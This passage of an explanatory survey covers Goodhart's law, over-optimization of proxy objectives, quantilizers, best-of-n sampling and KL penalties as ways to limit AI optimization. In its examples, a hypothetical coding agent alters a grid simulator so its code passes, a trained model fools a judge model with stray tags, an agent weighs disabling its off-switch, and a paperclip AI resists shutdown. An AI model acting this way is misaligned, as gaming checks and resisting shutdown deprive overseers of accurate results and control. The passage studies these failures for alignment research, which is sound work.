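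They then ask why the rule should count the distributions on which a policy is good enough, rather than those on which it is best. They answer by comparing the distributions to voters. Suppose 40 percent favor a carbon tax and 60 percent favor combining it with subsidies. If each can vote only for its favorite, the combined policy wins. But if someone splits it into two versions, with larger and smaller subsidies, its supporters may divide evenly, 30 percent each, and the tax wins. Under approval voting, where each voter supports every acceptable option, the 60 percent can support both versions. Vote splitting matters for policy because analysts can divide almost any proposal into as many versions as they like.

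The argument works only with a fixed threshold. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making usually measure regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. Suppose a policy is good enough if it comes within 20 points of the best. A policy worth 50 then passes when the best is worth 60, but fails if someone proposes one worth 75. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute threshold, and add that an unavoidable catastrophe is still just as catastrophic. If runaway warming were already certain to make the planet uninhabitable, every policy would have low regret even though the outcome would be catastrophic.

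They also avoid Slote's problem with pointless losses, because they treat robust satisfactoriness as only a necessary condition for a rational choice. An analyst can still reject a policy if another equally robust one is better in every future. They don't claim to have established the rule, and they think the strongest obstacle is that other voting methods, which need no threshold, may be better than approval voting. Nobody can check the rule's track record yet, because the policies in question will take so long to play out.

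Their version shares the probability rule's main fault. A policy that does well enough on 95 percent of the distributions and is expected to ruin civilization on the rest would beat one that does well enough on 94 percent and falls slightly short on the others. An analyst could prevent this by setting the threshold just above catastrophe, so that the second policy passes on every distribution. But then a policy with results barely better than catastrophe would count the same as one that makes people flourish, and the analyst would need another rule to choose between them.

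## Why pursuing an imperfect objective harder can make outcomes worse

The rules for risky choices assume that the agent scores outcomes correctly and is unsure only which one will occur. An AI system usually works with a proxy objective, so its scores can be wrong too. Raising the proxy score often improves the real results at first, but beyond some point it may make them worse, which is called over-optimization. The general idea is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

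Suppose a system is choosing among a vast number of ways to run an automated help line. Half are worth 10 and half are worth 0, so a random pick is worth 5 on average. The system sees only a score for each option, which is its true value plus an unrelated error. It sets a minimum score and picks at random among the options that reach it. To score 110, an option worth 10 needs an error of 100, while a worthless one needs an error of 110. So a high minimum helps only if errors of 110 are much rarer than errors of 100.

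The table gives the average true value of the options that reach each minimum. The chance of an error of at least x is 10^(−x²/100) in the light-tailed case, 2^(−x/5) in the exponential case, and 1/x² (for x ≥ 1) in the heavy-tailed case.

| Minimum score | Light-tailed errors | Exponential errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 9.41 | 8 | 9.92 |
| 20 | 9.99 | 8 | 8 |
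| 110 | 10 | 8 | 5.48 |
| 1,010 | 10 | 8 | 5.05 |

Light-tailed errors become so much rarer with each increase in size that a very high score nearly guarantees a good option. In the exponential case, errors become four times rarer with every additional 10 points, however large they already are, so raising the minimum from 11 to 1,010 makes no difference. Heavy-tailed errors of 1,010 are almost as common as errors of 1,000, so a very high score indicates a huge error and is almost no evidence of a good option.

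A maximizer in effect sets its minimum acceptable score as high as it can. A satisficer can make the same mistake by setting its threshold too high. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that this kind of selection could describe a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions. When errors are heavy-tailed, a satisficer with a threshold of 11 does almost perfectly, while one with a threshold of 1,010 does hardly better than chance.

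### Heavy and light tails

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results like these for several families of distributions. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, like the heavy-tailed errors in the table, the average true value of the selected options rises at first as selection gets stronger, then falls back to that of a random choice. If the true values have the heavier tail, the options with the highest scores also have very high true values. Kwa and colleagues proved more general versions for errors that are independent of the true values.

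Optimizing a proxy too hard can make outcomes worse even when the proxy correlates strongly with true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with power-law errors and a correlation of 0.9 between score and true value, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Results can be much worse when errors depend on true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of true value.

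Another simulation modeled a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift toward whatever she has already seen. The proxy for her satisfaction underestimated this shift. Among 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with her real satisfaction. The best version had a true score of 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true score of only 986.

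*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines cases where the errors in a proxy depend on the true values. When both are normally distributed and the true values vary more than the errors, selecting for higher proxy scores keeps improving the results. But in one heavy-tailed case, the expected true value falls toward its minimum as the required proxy score rises, and it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. At very high scores, doubling the required score cuts the expected true value to a quarter for one error distribution and to an eighth for another with a lighter tail. Knowing which tail is heavier therefore isn't always enough to predict the effect of selecting harder.

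In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply these results to general-purpose AI. They argue that error is unavoidable because developers can't write down everything they want, and training never produces a model that fully satisfies even the objective they did write down. Training falls short because a model can represent only some functions, it learns from limited data, and training stops before it finds the best solution. They think harmful over-optimization is a plausible default for such systems, since errors can grow in any respect the proxy leaves out. They also argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful, because measuring the errors would require a formal statement of the true goal. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping training early or restricting the model's size.

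Their claim about the default goes beyond the theorems, which cover only particular distributions. Kwa and colleagues found that rewards from two open reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were mostly consistent with light tails. This is weak evidence against the claim, since the models were small and the errors probably weren't independent of true quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect larger errors under strong optimization, which pushes a model toward unusual answers that the reward model rarely saw in training, where length or a confident tone can dominate the score. The claim about locating the breaking point is more secure, because it holds whichever tail is heavier.

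### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy must contain to be safe. In their model, the designer's true reward function gives every outcome a value from −1 to 1. She gives the agent a proxy reward function, which she might write in code or learn from people's choices. The agent finds out exactly how its environment works, then adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both functions depend only on outcomes, so Marklund and colleagues call them consequentialist.

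They define catastrophe using two baselines. One is an uninformed policy, which reflects no knowledge of the environment or the true reward. A robot following such a policy would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The expected true reward of the best uninformed policy is called the contemporary value, V₀.

The other baseline is an agent that understands its environment perfectly but maximizes an uninformed reward function, such as a randomly initialized neural network. If such an agent were superintelligent, it might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The primordial value is the expected true reward from the best such function. Marklund and colleagues take it to be near zero and far below V₀. They set a safety threshold, V†, between the two baselines and call performance below it catastrophic. A catastrophe in this sense is worse than what a useless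 machine would produce, but it need not involve any deaths.

One example is a coding agent that manages software for a power grid. Its proxy objective rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent could hardly do this much damage, because nobody would accept its code.

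Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward if expected performance is to reach V†:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest. D measures how far V† is above the result of maximizing an uninformed reward function. If ε is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, then

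D = V† log₂(V†/ε) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − ε)).

D grows roughly with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The designer also doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so she has to identify about 1/p safe ones for the agent to find one it can reach. If the proxy contains less information than the theorem requires, a perfect maximizer's expected performance is catastrophic.

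Suppose V† is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. D is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total by supposing that it takes terabytes to specify one outcome, such as a full record of everything a coding agent will observe. But if one outcome in a thousand is safe, identifying a safe one takes only about 10 bits. The requirement is impractical only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare or p is far smaller than one in a billion. Safe outcomes may be that rare among all the ways a superintelligent agent could arrange the world, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are.

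The proof depends on several other assumptions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and never revises it.
- The agent knows the environment perfectly and maximizes expected proxy reward exactly.
- The true reward depends only on the outcome, and the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. Learning that an outcome is good therefore tells the agent nothing about similar outcomes.
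- True rewards are unrelated to which outcomes, or mixtures of outcomes, the agent can bring about.

A second theorem relaxes the assumption of independent rewards by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group are equally good, and rewards are still independent between groups. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to remain enormous, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same environments. But p now refers to the most attainable group. If the agent can nearly always reach some group, such as the outcomes in which it changes almost nothing, p is close to 1 and the requirement shrinks to about D.

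A more hopeful theorem from the same paper, Goldilocks' Law, applies to an agent that weighs expected proxy reward against a penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some strength of optimization give an expected true reward above V₀, provided that those policies don't always perform equally well. A capable agent limited by the right amount can therefore do better than a useless one.

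The proof uses a proxy made of a weak signal of the true reward plus random noise, and shows that optimizing it very slightly is better than not optimizing at all. This doesn't show that every proxy is useful at some strength of optimization, or how to find the right strength. Optimization is also limited here by a penalty on unusual policies rather than a threshold for outcomes, so the result supports mild optimization more directly than satisficing.

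### When the proxy includes everything that matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), identified conditions under which optimizing a proxy that omits something people value eventually makes them arbitrarily worse off. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* goes further and considers proxies that include every valued feature but weigh them differently than people do.

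In the paper's example, an AI agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, and its proxy rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer but more satisfying meals. On the frontier, the restaurant can't improve one feature without reducing the other. The paper proves that every point on this frontier maximizes some proxy of this kind, including the point with the most meals and no satisfaction.

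Suppose the restaurant can serve up to 100 meals, and satisfaction is 100 minus the number of meals. The owner wants a balance, so she values each outcome at the number of meals times satisfaction, which is highest at 50 × 50 = 2,500. The agent's proxy is 1.1 times the number of meals plus satisfaction. This rises from 100 to 110 as the number of meals goes from 0 to 100, so a maximizer serves 100 terrible meals, with zero satisfaction and no value to the owner. A satisficer that picked at random among the plans scoring at least 105 would serve between 50 and 100 meals and achieve about 1,660 on average for the owner. But a satisficer that picked the highest-scoring acceptable plan would also serve 100 meals.

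The paper also models errors about particular states of the world. In its example, two trains approach a junction where an agent controls two switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but rates the crash 1 is right about three of the four settings, but it will crash the trains because it chooses the setting it rates highest. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so an agent could be right about 99.9 percent of them and still do just as much harm because of a single mistake.

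The danger is smaller if people regard many states as perfect. If 300 of the 1,024 settings were perfect, and people gave at least two different ratings to the rest, a proxy would have to be wrong about at least 301 settings to guarantee the worst result under strong optimization. This larger margin for error comes from what people value, so designers can't create it just by giving the agent a threshold.

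### Blaming the objective instead

Someone who favors maximizing can accept all of these results and argue that the objective is at fault. In the heavy-tailed version of the help line, an option that scores 11 is almost certainly worth 10, while one that scores 1,010 has an expected value of only about 5.07. An agent that knew how errors were distributed would choose the option scoring 11 because it maximizes expected true value, even though the choice looks moderate.

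Stuart Armstrong defends a general form of this reply in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He proposes that the agent assign probabilities to many possible utility functions and maximize the average. If designers have good reason to think a more cautious rule would do better, they can use that reason to improve the average. This fits Pettit's thesis A, that a maximizer may have good reason to adopt a policy of moderation. Armstrong also warns that a cautious rule can make reckless trade-offs. An agent that cares only about the worst case might sacrifice any amount of ordinary good for a tiny chance of improving that case.

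Uncertainty can also give an agent a reason to accept correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell in which an agent can act, shut itself down, or let a person decide. Suppose the agent thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 2. If a person would allow the plan only if it was good, deferring to her has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

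The benefit of deferring depends on how uncertain the agent is and how reliable the person is. If she makes the wrong decision 30 percent of the time, deferring is still worth 3. But if the agent is 95 percent sure that its plan is good, acting is worth 9, while deferring to someone who is wrong 10 percent of the time is worth only 8.5. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is not fully rational, the agent must have some uncertainty to leave its off-switch alone. Even an uncertain agent may prefer to disable the switch if it can get the same information elsewhere.

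An agent can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI is unsure which color that is, but it still resists being shut down. Armstrong similarly concedes that averaging over utility functions won't help if all of them omit something important. If an agent's possible objectives involve only economic output and human survival, it will never care whether people are happy.

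In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski argues in reply to Armstrong that uncertainty helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In the comments, he points out that an average of imperfect objectives is itself an imperfect objective, and that strong optimization may sacrifice the true objective to satisfy the others. Another commenter replies that the agent should ask its overseer whenever plausible objectives disagree. Demski answers that further questions will eventually stop being worth asking, and the agent will then optimize whatever mixture of objectives remains.

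The theorems count against only some versions of the maximizer's reply. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* covers an agent that pursues a fixed value function, not one that revises it. Marklund and colleagues do extend their bound to an agent that replaces each proxy reward with its best estimate of the true reward, given the proxy. This replacement never lowers the agent's expected performance, but it can't supply information that the proxy lacks.

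However, that agent ignores information in the environment about the designer's values. In their model, ordinary, uninformed policies can lead to much better outcomes than pursuing an arbitrary goal. An agent that started with the correct probabilities and took this into account would expect at least V₀, because it could always adopt the best uninformed policy. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents should keep learning about preferences from people and the environment, but they leave open when this would prevent catastrophe.

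So the theorems don't refute someone who defends maximizing by proposing an agent with the right kind of uncertainty, but they don't show that anyone can build such an agent. On the help line, an agent that wrongly believed the errors were light-tailed would be confident that an option scoring 1,010 was worth 10, when its expected value is about 5.07. If the agent maximized, it would choose that option. A designer who suspected such a mistake could limit the damage by having the agent avoid extreme scores, but she would still have to decide which scores were extreme.

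## Quantilizers and other forms of mild optimization

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit optimization that doesn't require the designer to say which scores are extreme. Her agent, the quantilizer, relies on a base distribution, a reference spread of ordinary actions such as those people take. MIRI's *New paper*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced her work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The algorithm has three steps:

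1. Choose a base distribution, for example by recording how often people take each action in the same situation.
2. Rank the actions by their expected score on the proxy objective.
3. Starting from the top, collect actions until they make up a fraction q of the base distribution, then pick one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Suppose a company records how its staff handle complaints on the help line, and sets q at 0.1.

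| Response to a complaint | Customer rating | How often staff do it | How often the quantilizer does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund money the customer has no claim to | 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Find and fix the cause | 90 | 4.9% | 49% |
| Fix the immediate problem | 80 | 15% | 50% |
| Read out the standard advice | 60 | 60% | 0% |
| Hang up | 0 | 20% | 0% |

The top two responses make up 5 percent of what the staff do, so the quantilizer adds a third of the next response to reach 10 percent. It then multiplies each included share by ten. Its average rating is about 85, compared with 53 for the staff. A maximizer would give an unearned refund on every call, while the quantilizer does so once in a hundred calls. At q = 1 the quantilizer would imitate the staff, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer limited to responses the staff sometimes give.

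### The guarantee

Let D(a) be the base probability of an action and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer either drops an action or makes it at most 1/q times as likely, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be any cost that the proxy leaves out, provided that it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a),

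which is 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is. She needs to know only that ordinary behavior seldom incurs it.

This applies to disasters if the cost is 1 when an action causes a disaster and 0 otherwise, because the expected cost is then the chance of a disaster. If people cause a disaster with a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one with a probability of at most one in ten thousand, while a maximizer's risk has no such limit. The quantilizer's risk rises that far only if all the disastrous actions are in the top 1 percent by proxy score. If they are just as common there as elsewhere, the risk stays at one in a million.

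Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy score. An agent that keeps every possible cost within 1/q times its base level can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, since all the cost might come from that one action. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under this cap by raising the probabilities of the top-ranked actions to the cap and dropping the rest.

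MIRI presents quantilizing as a way to make satisficing precise. A satisficing machine might reach its threshold by building a maximizer, but MIRI claims that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people hardly ever do.

### Where the guarantee gives little protection

The guarantee limits the quantilizer's risk only relative to the base distribution, so the base distribution has to be safe already. If people cause a disaster one time in a hundred, then at q = 0.01 the upper limit on the quantilizer's probability of disaster is 1, and the guarantee provides no protection.

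The gains over the base distribution may also be small. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does about as well as the best 1% of what people already do. If only one attempt in a billion would cure a disease, q has to be around one in a billion for the agent to find the cure reliably, and the guarantee then allows every risk to grow a billionfold.

Risk also accumulates over many steps. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, and people have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster at each. Their total risk is about one in a thousand. An agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.01 could have a total risk of nearly one in ten.

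Even this assumes that each step is dangerous or safe by itself. The limit is much weaker when harm comes from a combination of steps. If q is 0.01, a pair of actions can become 1/q², or 10,000, times as likely, and a sequence of three can become a million times as likely. For example, an agent that wrote software one character at a time could produce a virus by choosing only characters that programmers often type.

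Quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps restores the factor of 1/q, but it gives up most of the benefit. Suppose a plan has 100 independent steps, and people's scores on each step are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they average 50 in total. With q = 0.01, an agent that quantilizes each step averages 99.5, while one that quantilizes whole plans averages about 58, because hardly any ordinary plan goes well at every step.

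Finally, the derivation fails if some costs are negative, meaning that some actions do good that the proxy leaves out. Suppose that 99 percent of ordinary actions bring a hidden benefit of 10, and 1 percent bring a hidden loss of 990. The average is zero, so ordinary behavior seems harmless. But if the harmful actions have the highest proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses only those actions and loses 990 every time.

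Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves a general version of this result. If the hidden value of ordinary actions averages at least −k and never exceeds c, the quantilizer's expected hidden value is at least

−(k + (1 − q)c) / q.

With c = 0 this is Taylor's guarantee, and with k = 0 and c = 10 it gives the loss of 990. If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, no quantilizer with q below 1 has any guarantee, and only imitating the base distribution is safe. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing, not from anything in between.

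How serious this is depends on the task. In a blog post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that a fully general, autonomous agent could do astronomical good or harm, since even ordinary actions have long chains of consequences. He is more hopeful about limited tasks where doing slightly better than a person is enough. Even then, people must have included everything important in either the objective or the behavior they demonstrate, and the agent must not make rare, unnoticed benefits rarer.

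### Experiments with three simulated tasks

In work for the 2019 SafeML workshop, Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy objective that differed from the true one.

| Task | Proxy objective | True objective | What an agent trained on the proxy did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Keep the car far to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
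| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Lean forward | Stay up and move forward | Leaned over and fell |
| Video Pinball | Score points | Score points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The base distributions came from 901 runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball, all played by people. Carey ranked the runs by proxy score and trained neural networks to imitate only the top half, quarter, tenth or hundredth. He compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated all the runs and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

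The quantilizers did better on the true objective than the maximizing agents in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than the plain imitator, but those with higher values of q were barely better. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore holds for the imitation baseline only in Hopper.

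The results also don't follow the theory closely. Only Video Pinball met the condition for the guarantee, since trapping the ball could lower the true score and nothing could raise it above the proxy. Yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper. Carey notes that his networks learned from only a sample of human play and copied it imperfectly. A small q makes both problems worse, because the top 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four games.

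LessWrong's *Quantilization* still calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design, but two methods that developers use with language models limit optimization in a similar way.

### Best-of-n sampling

A language model already supplies a base distribution over answers. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Developers use this to improve answers, but it also limits how far the system can depart from the model's ordinary behavior. The chance that a particular answer appears among n attempts is at most n times its chance of appearing in one. If harm is measured on a scale that never goes below zero, the expected harm from the returned answer is therefore at most n times that from a single ordinary answer. The best of 100 thus has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with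 q = 0.01.

The two methods still choose differently. The best of 100 answers has only a 63 percent chance of being in the top 1 percent of what the model would write, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks from that top 1 percent. A developer could approximate that quantilizer by drawing 1,000 answers and picking one of the ten best at random.

This guarantee is useful against rare disasters but not common mistakes. If the system draws 512 answers, it has no protection against any error the model makes more than once in 512 attempts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured how much this matters with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on two sets of math problems (GSM8K and MATH-500) and a set of varied reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). As the number of samples grew, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell.

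| Test | Reward model: peak | Reward model: 512 samples | With penalty: peak | With penalty: 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The last two columns show the effect of a penalty for unusual answers, which Yu and colleagues call caution. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score. This greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K, which had supplied the training questions, but much of the decline on BigBench-Hard remained. Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model did best there, with 22.1 percent at 512 samples, so using the reward model apparently made the choice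 of answers worse overall on those questions.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. The paper calls this the inevitability of reward hacking, but the theorem allows the reward to rise and then fall, keep rising, keep falling, or fall and then rise. The theorem is useful because it means there is at most one peak to look for. The paper's search algorithm needs answers scored by both the proxy and the true objective, so a developer who can't measure the true objective can't use the algorithm to choose n.

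### Penalties for departing from a reference model

The other common method limits training rather than the choice among finished answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model. They often subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before this training. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the distribution with the best balance of reward and penalty gives each answer x a probability of

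reference(x) × exp(reward(x)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large λ keeps the model close to the reference, while a very small one makes it almost a maximizer.

Best-of-n sampling can come very close to this distribution. Khalaf and colleagues drew the number of samples from a Poisson distribution instead of fixing it. When the two methods had the same expected proxy reward and the reference model's scores were evenly spread, their divergences from the reference model differed by at most 0.007.

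The methods differ much more when a rare answer has an extreme score. Suppose the reference model would write an answer once in a trillion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most once in ten billion attempts, whatever its score, and the same limit applies to choosing the best of 100 samples. Under the formula above, the answer becomes more likely than not if its score is 28λ higher than all the others, because e²⁸ is more than a trillion. The penalty limits how much more likely an answer can become only when the scores have a limited range. If they all lie within 10λ of each other, no answer can become more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely.

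The penalty also does little about errors among ordinary answers. *GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, notes that when two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities after training depends only on the difference in their proxy rewards. If the worse output's proxy reward is higher by 3λ, the trained model produces it about 20 times as often as the better one. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, likewise concludes that this kind of training can amplify errors in the reward.

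*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without the penalty, using two small Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and the GSM8K problems. In some runs a fixed rule checked the format and the final answer, and in others a second language model judged whether each answer was correct.

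| Training method | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a judge scored the answers and training had no KL penalty, the larger model ended up far worse than it began. Ackermann and colleagues found that this kind of training produced answers full of brackets and HTML tags that fooled the judge. The KL penalty prevented this collapse, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy when a rule checked the answers. Some developers have therefore dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

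Gradient regularization, the method in the last row, steers training away from solutions where a small change in the model would sharply change the reward, rather than keeping the model close to a reference. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the proxy is often wrong at such solutions. Since gradient regularization reached 67.8 percent with the same judge, the KL penalty either still let the model exploit the judge or kept it from learning things it should have learned. The accuracies alone don't show which.

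### Gillen's argument for a bigger target

Each of these methods has a setting that someone must choose (q, n or λ). Jeremy Gillen proposed a principled way to choose it in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, an online essay from January 2023. He argues that designers don't have to specify human values exactly if the agent knows how reliable its information about them is and optimizes only as hard as that reliability allows. Many imperfect descriptions of what people want would then be good enough, which makes the target bigger.

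In the simplest version of the argument, which Gillen credits to earlier work by Taylor, the proxy's average error over ordinary actions is at most k. By the same reasoning as before, the average error over a quantilizer's actions is at most k/q, so its true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. Suppose the proxy scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the quantilizer's true performance is at least 1 − q/2 − k/q.

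| q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed true value, k = 0.01 | Guaranteed true value, k = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 0.014 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | None | 0.90 |

The best setting is q = √(2k), or about 0.14 for the less accurate proxy and 0.014 for the more accurate one. A designer who makes the proxy a hundred times more accurate can therefore let the agent be ten times more selective.

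Gillen's version replaces the single proxy with a probability distribution over possible utility functions, which the agent could learn from human-rated examples. The designer tests this distribution on held-out examples to get an upper limit on its average error in ordinary situations. The 1/q argument then bounds how much larger the error could become as the agent moves away from those situations. The agent chooses the mixture of policies with the best worst case across all utility functions consistent with that larger error. The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the agent also avoids the highest-scoring policies because its estimates for them are too uncertain.

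Gillen thinks this is easier than teaching an agent all of human values. The agent could learn a single task, such as running an experiment, and be uncertain about everything else. A rule such as "be less certain the further a situation is from the training examples" is also much simpler than an account of what people value in every situation.

The argument depends on the limit on error being true and reasonably tight. Gillen mentions a theoretical limit of about 16 percent on the error of an image classifier whose actual error was around 1.8 percent. If the limit in the example above were nine times too high, the best q would rise from 0.14 to 0.42 and the guaranteed value would fall from 0.86 to 0.58. One commenter on the essay objects that classical learning theory is a poor source of such limits because it wrongly predicts that neural networks will overfit. Testing on held-back examples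 avoids this problem, but it measures agreement with people's ratings, which may contain the same mistakes.

Another commenter points out that almost every way of restraining an agent, including the KL penalty, is the best response to some worst-case problem, so this only counts in a method's favor if designers face that problem. Gillen agrees, but replies that his version starts from a quantity designers can measure instead of a number they have to guess. This is an advantage over picking q by hand, as long as the ordinary situations in the test resemble those the agent will meet.

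A third objection is that a series of individually common actions can add up to a very uncommon plan. Gillen proposes choosing each action in light of the earlier ones, so that the agent in effect samples from a single distribution over whole plans. The commenter doubts that plans often divide up so neatly. Gillen himself raises the possibility that a quantilizer would build a maximizing successor, and suggests penalizing policies that gain much more power than expected.

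Another practical worry is that developers will always be tempted to allow slightly more optimization. Each increase may seem harmless until one goes too far. Gillen replies that people may be less tempted to change a value of q that comes from a calculation, but he acknowledges that they will be tempted to bypass his limits on capability. He has since said that most of what he wrote before mid-2023 doesn't represent his current views on how difficult alignment is.

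Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives some support to this worry. It predicts that satisficers and quantilizers would lose too much performance to be worth using, because they restrict an agent's planning on every task. It is more positive about myopic training, which limits how far ahead the agent learns to plan. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then code to pass them. If developers reward it for the final result, it can learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. Under myopic training, an overseer rates the tests by how useful they look, and the code's later success doesn't affect that rating. The agent then has no incentive to make the tests easy, however hard it optimizes each step.

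## AI agents that aim at a target level

Quantilizers and KL penalties limit how far an agent can depart from ordinary behavior while pursuing a high score. A designer could instead set a threshold and let the agent accept any plan whose expected score reaches it. Stuart Armstrong describes such an agent in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Its score is the number of paperclips it makes, and its threshold is 9. Once it is 90 percent sure it has made ten paperclips, its expected score is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and it can stop. A maximizer with the same score would try to turn the universe into paperclips.

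### Why a threshold may not make an agent safe

As in the help-line example, a threshold does not determine which acceptable plan an agent will choose. Armstrong later saw this as the real problem with satisficers. He imagines an agent that needs an expected score of only 0.5 and can press a button that makes one paperclip. Pressing the button is enough, but the agent could also first release a helper that turns the universe into cream cheese, or force people on Reddit to think up creative ways of pressing it. The threshold does not define a minimum, even though people expect a satisficer to do only the minimum necessary.

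The agent has no motive either to make cream cheese or to avoid making it, so its behavior depends on how it searches for plans. An agent that followed Simon's procedure would be harmless if its search began with ordinary plans. A quantilizer instead uses a base distribution to select a plan. The cream cheese example therefore shows that a threshold is only part of a design, not that every finished design would be dangerous.

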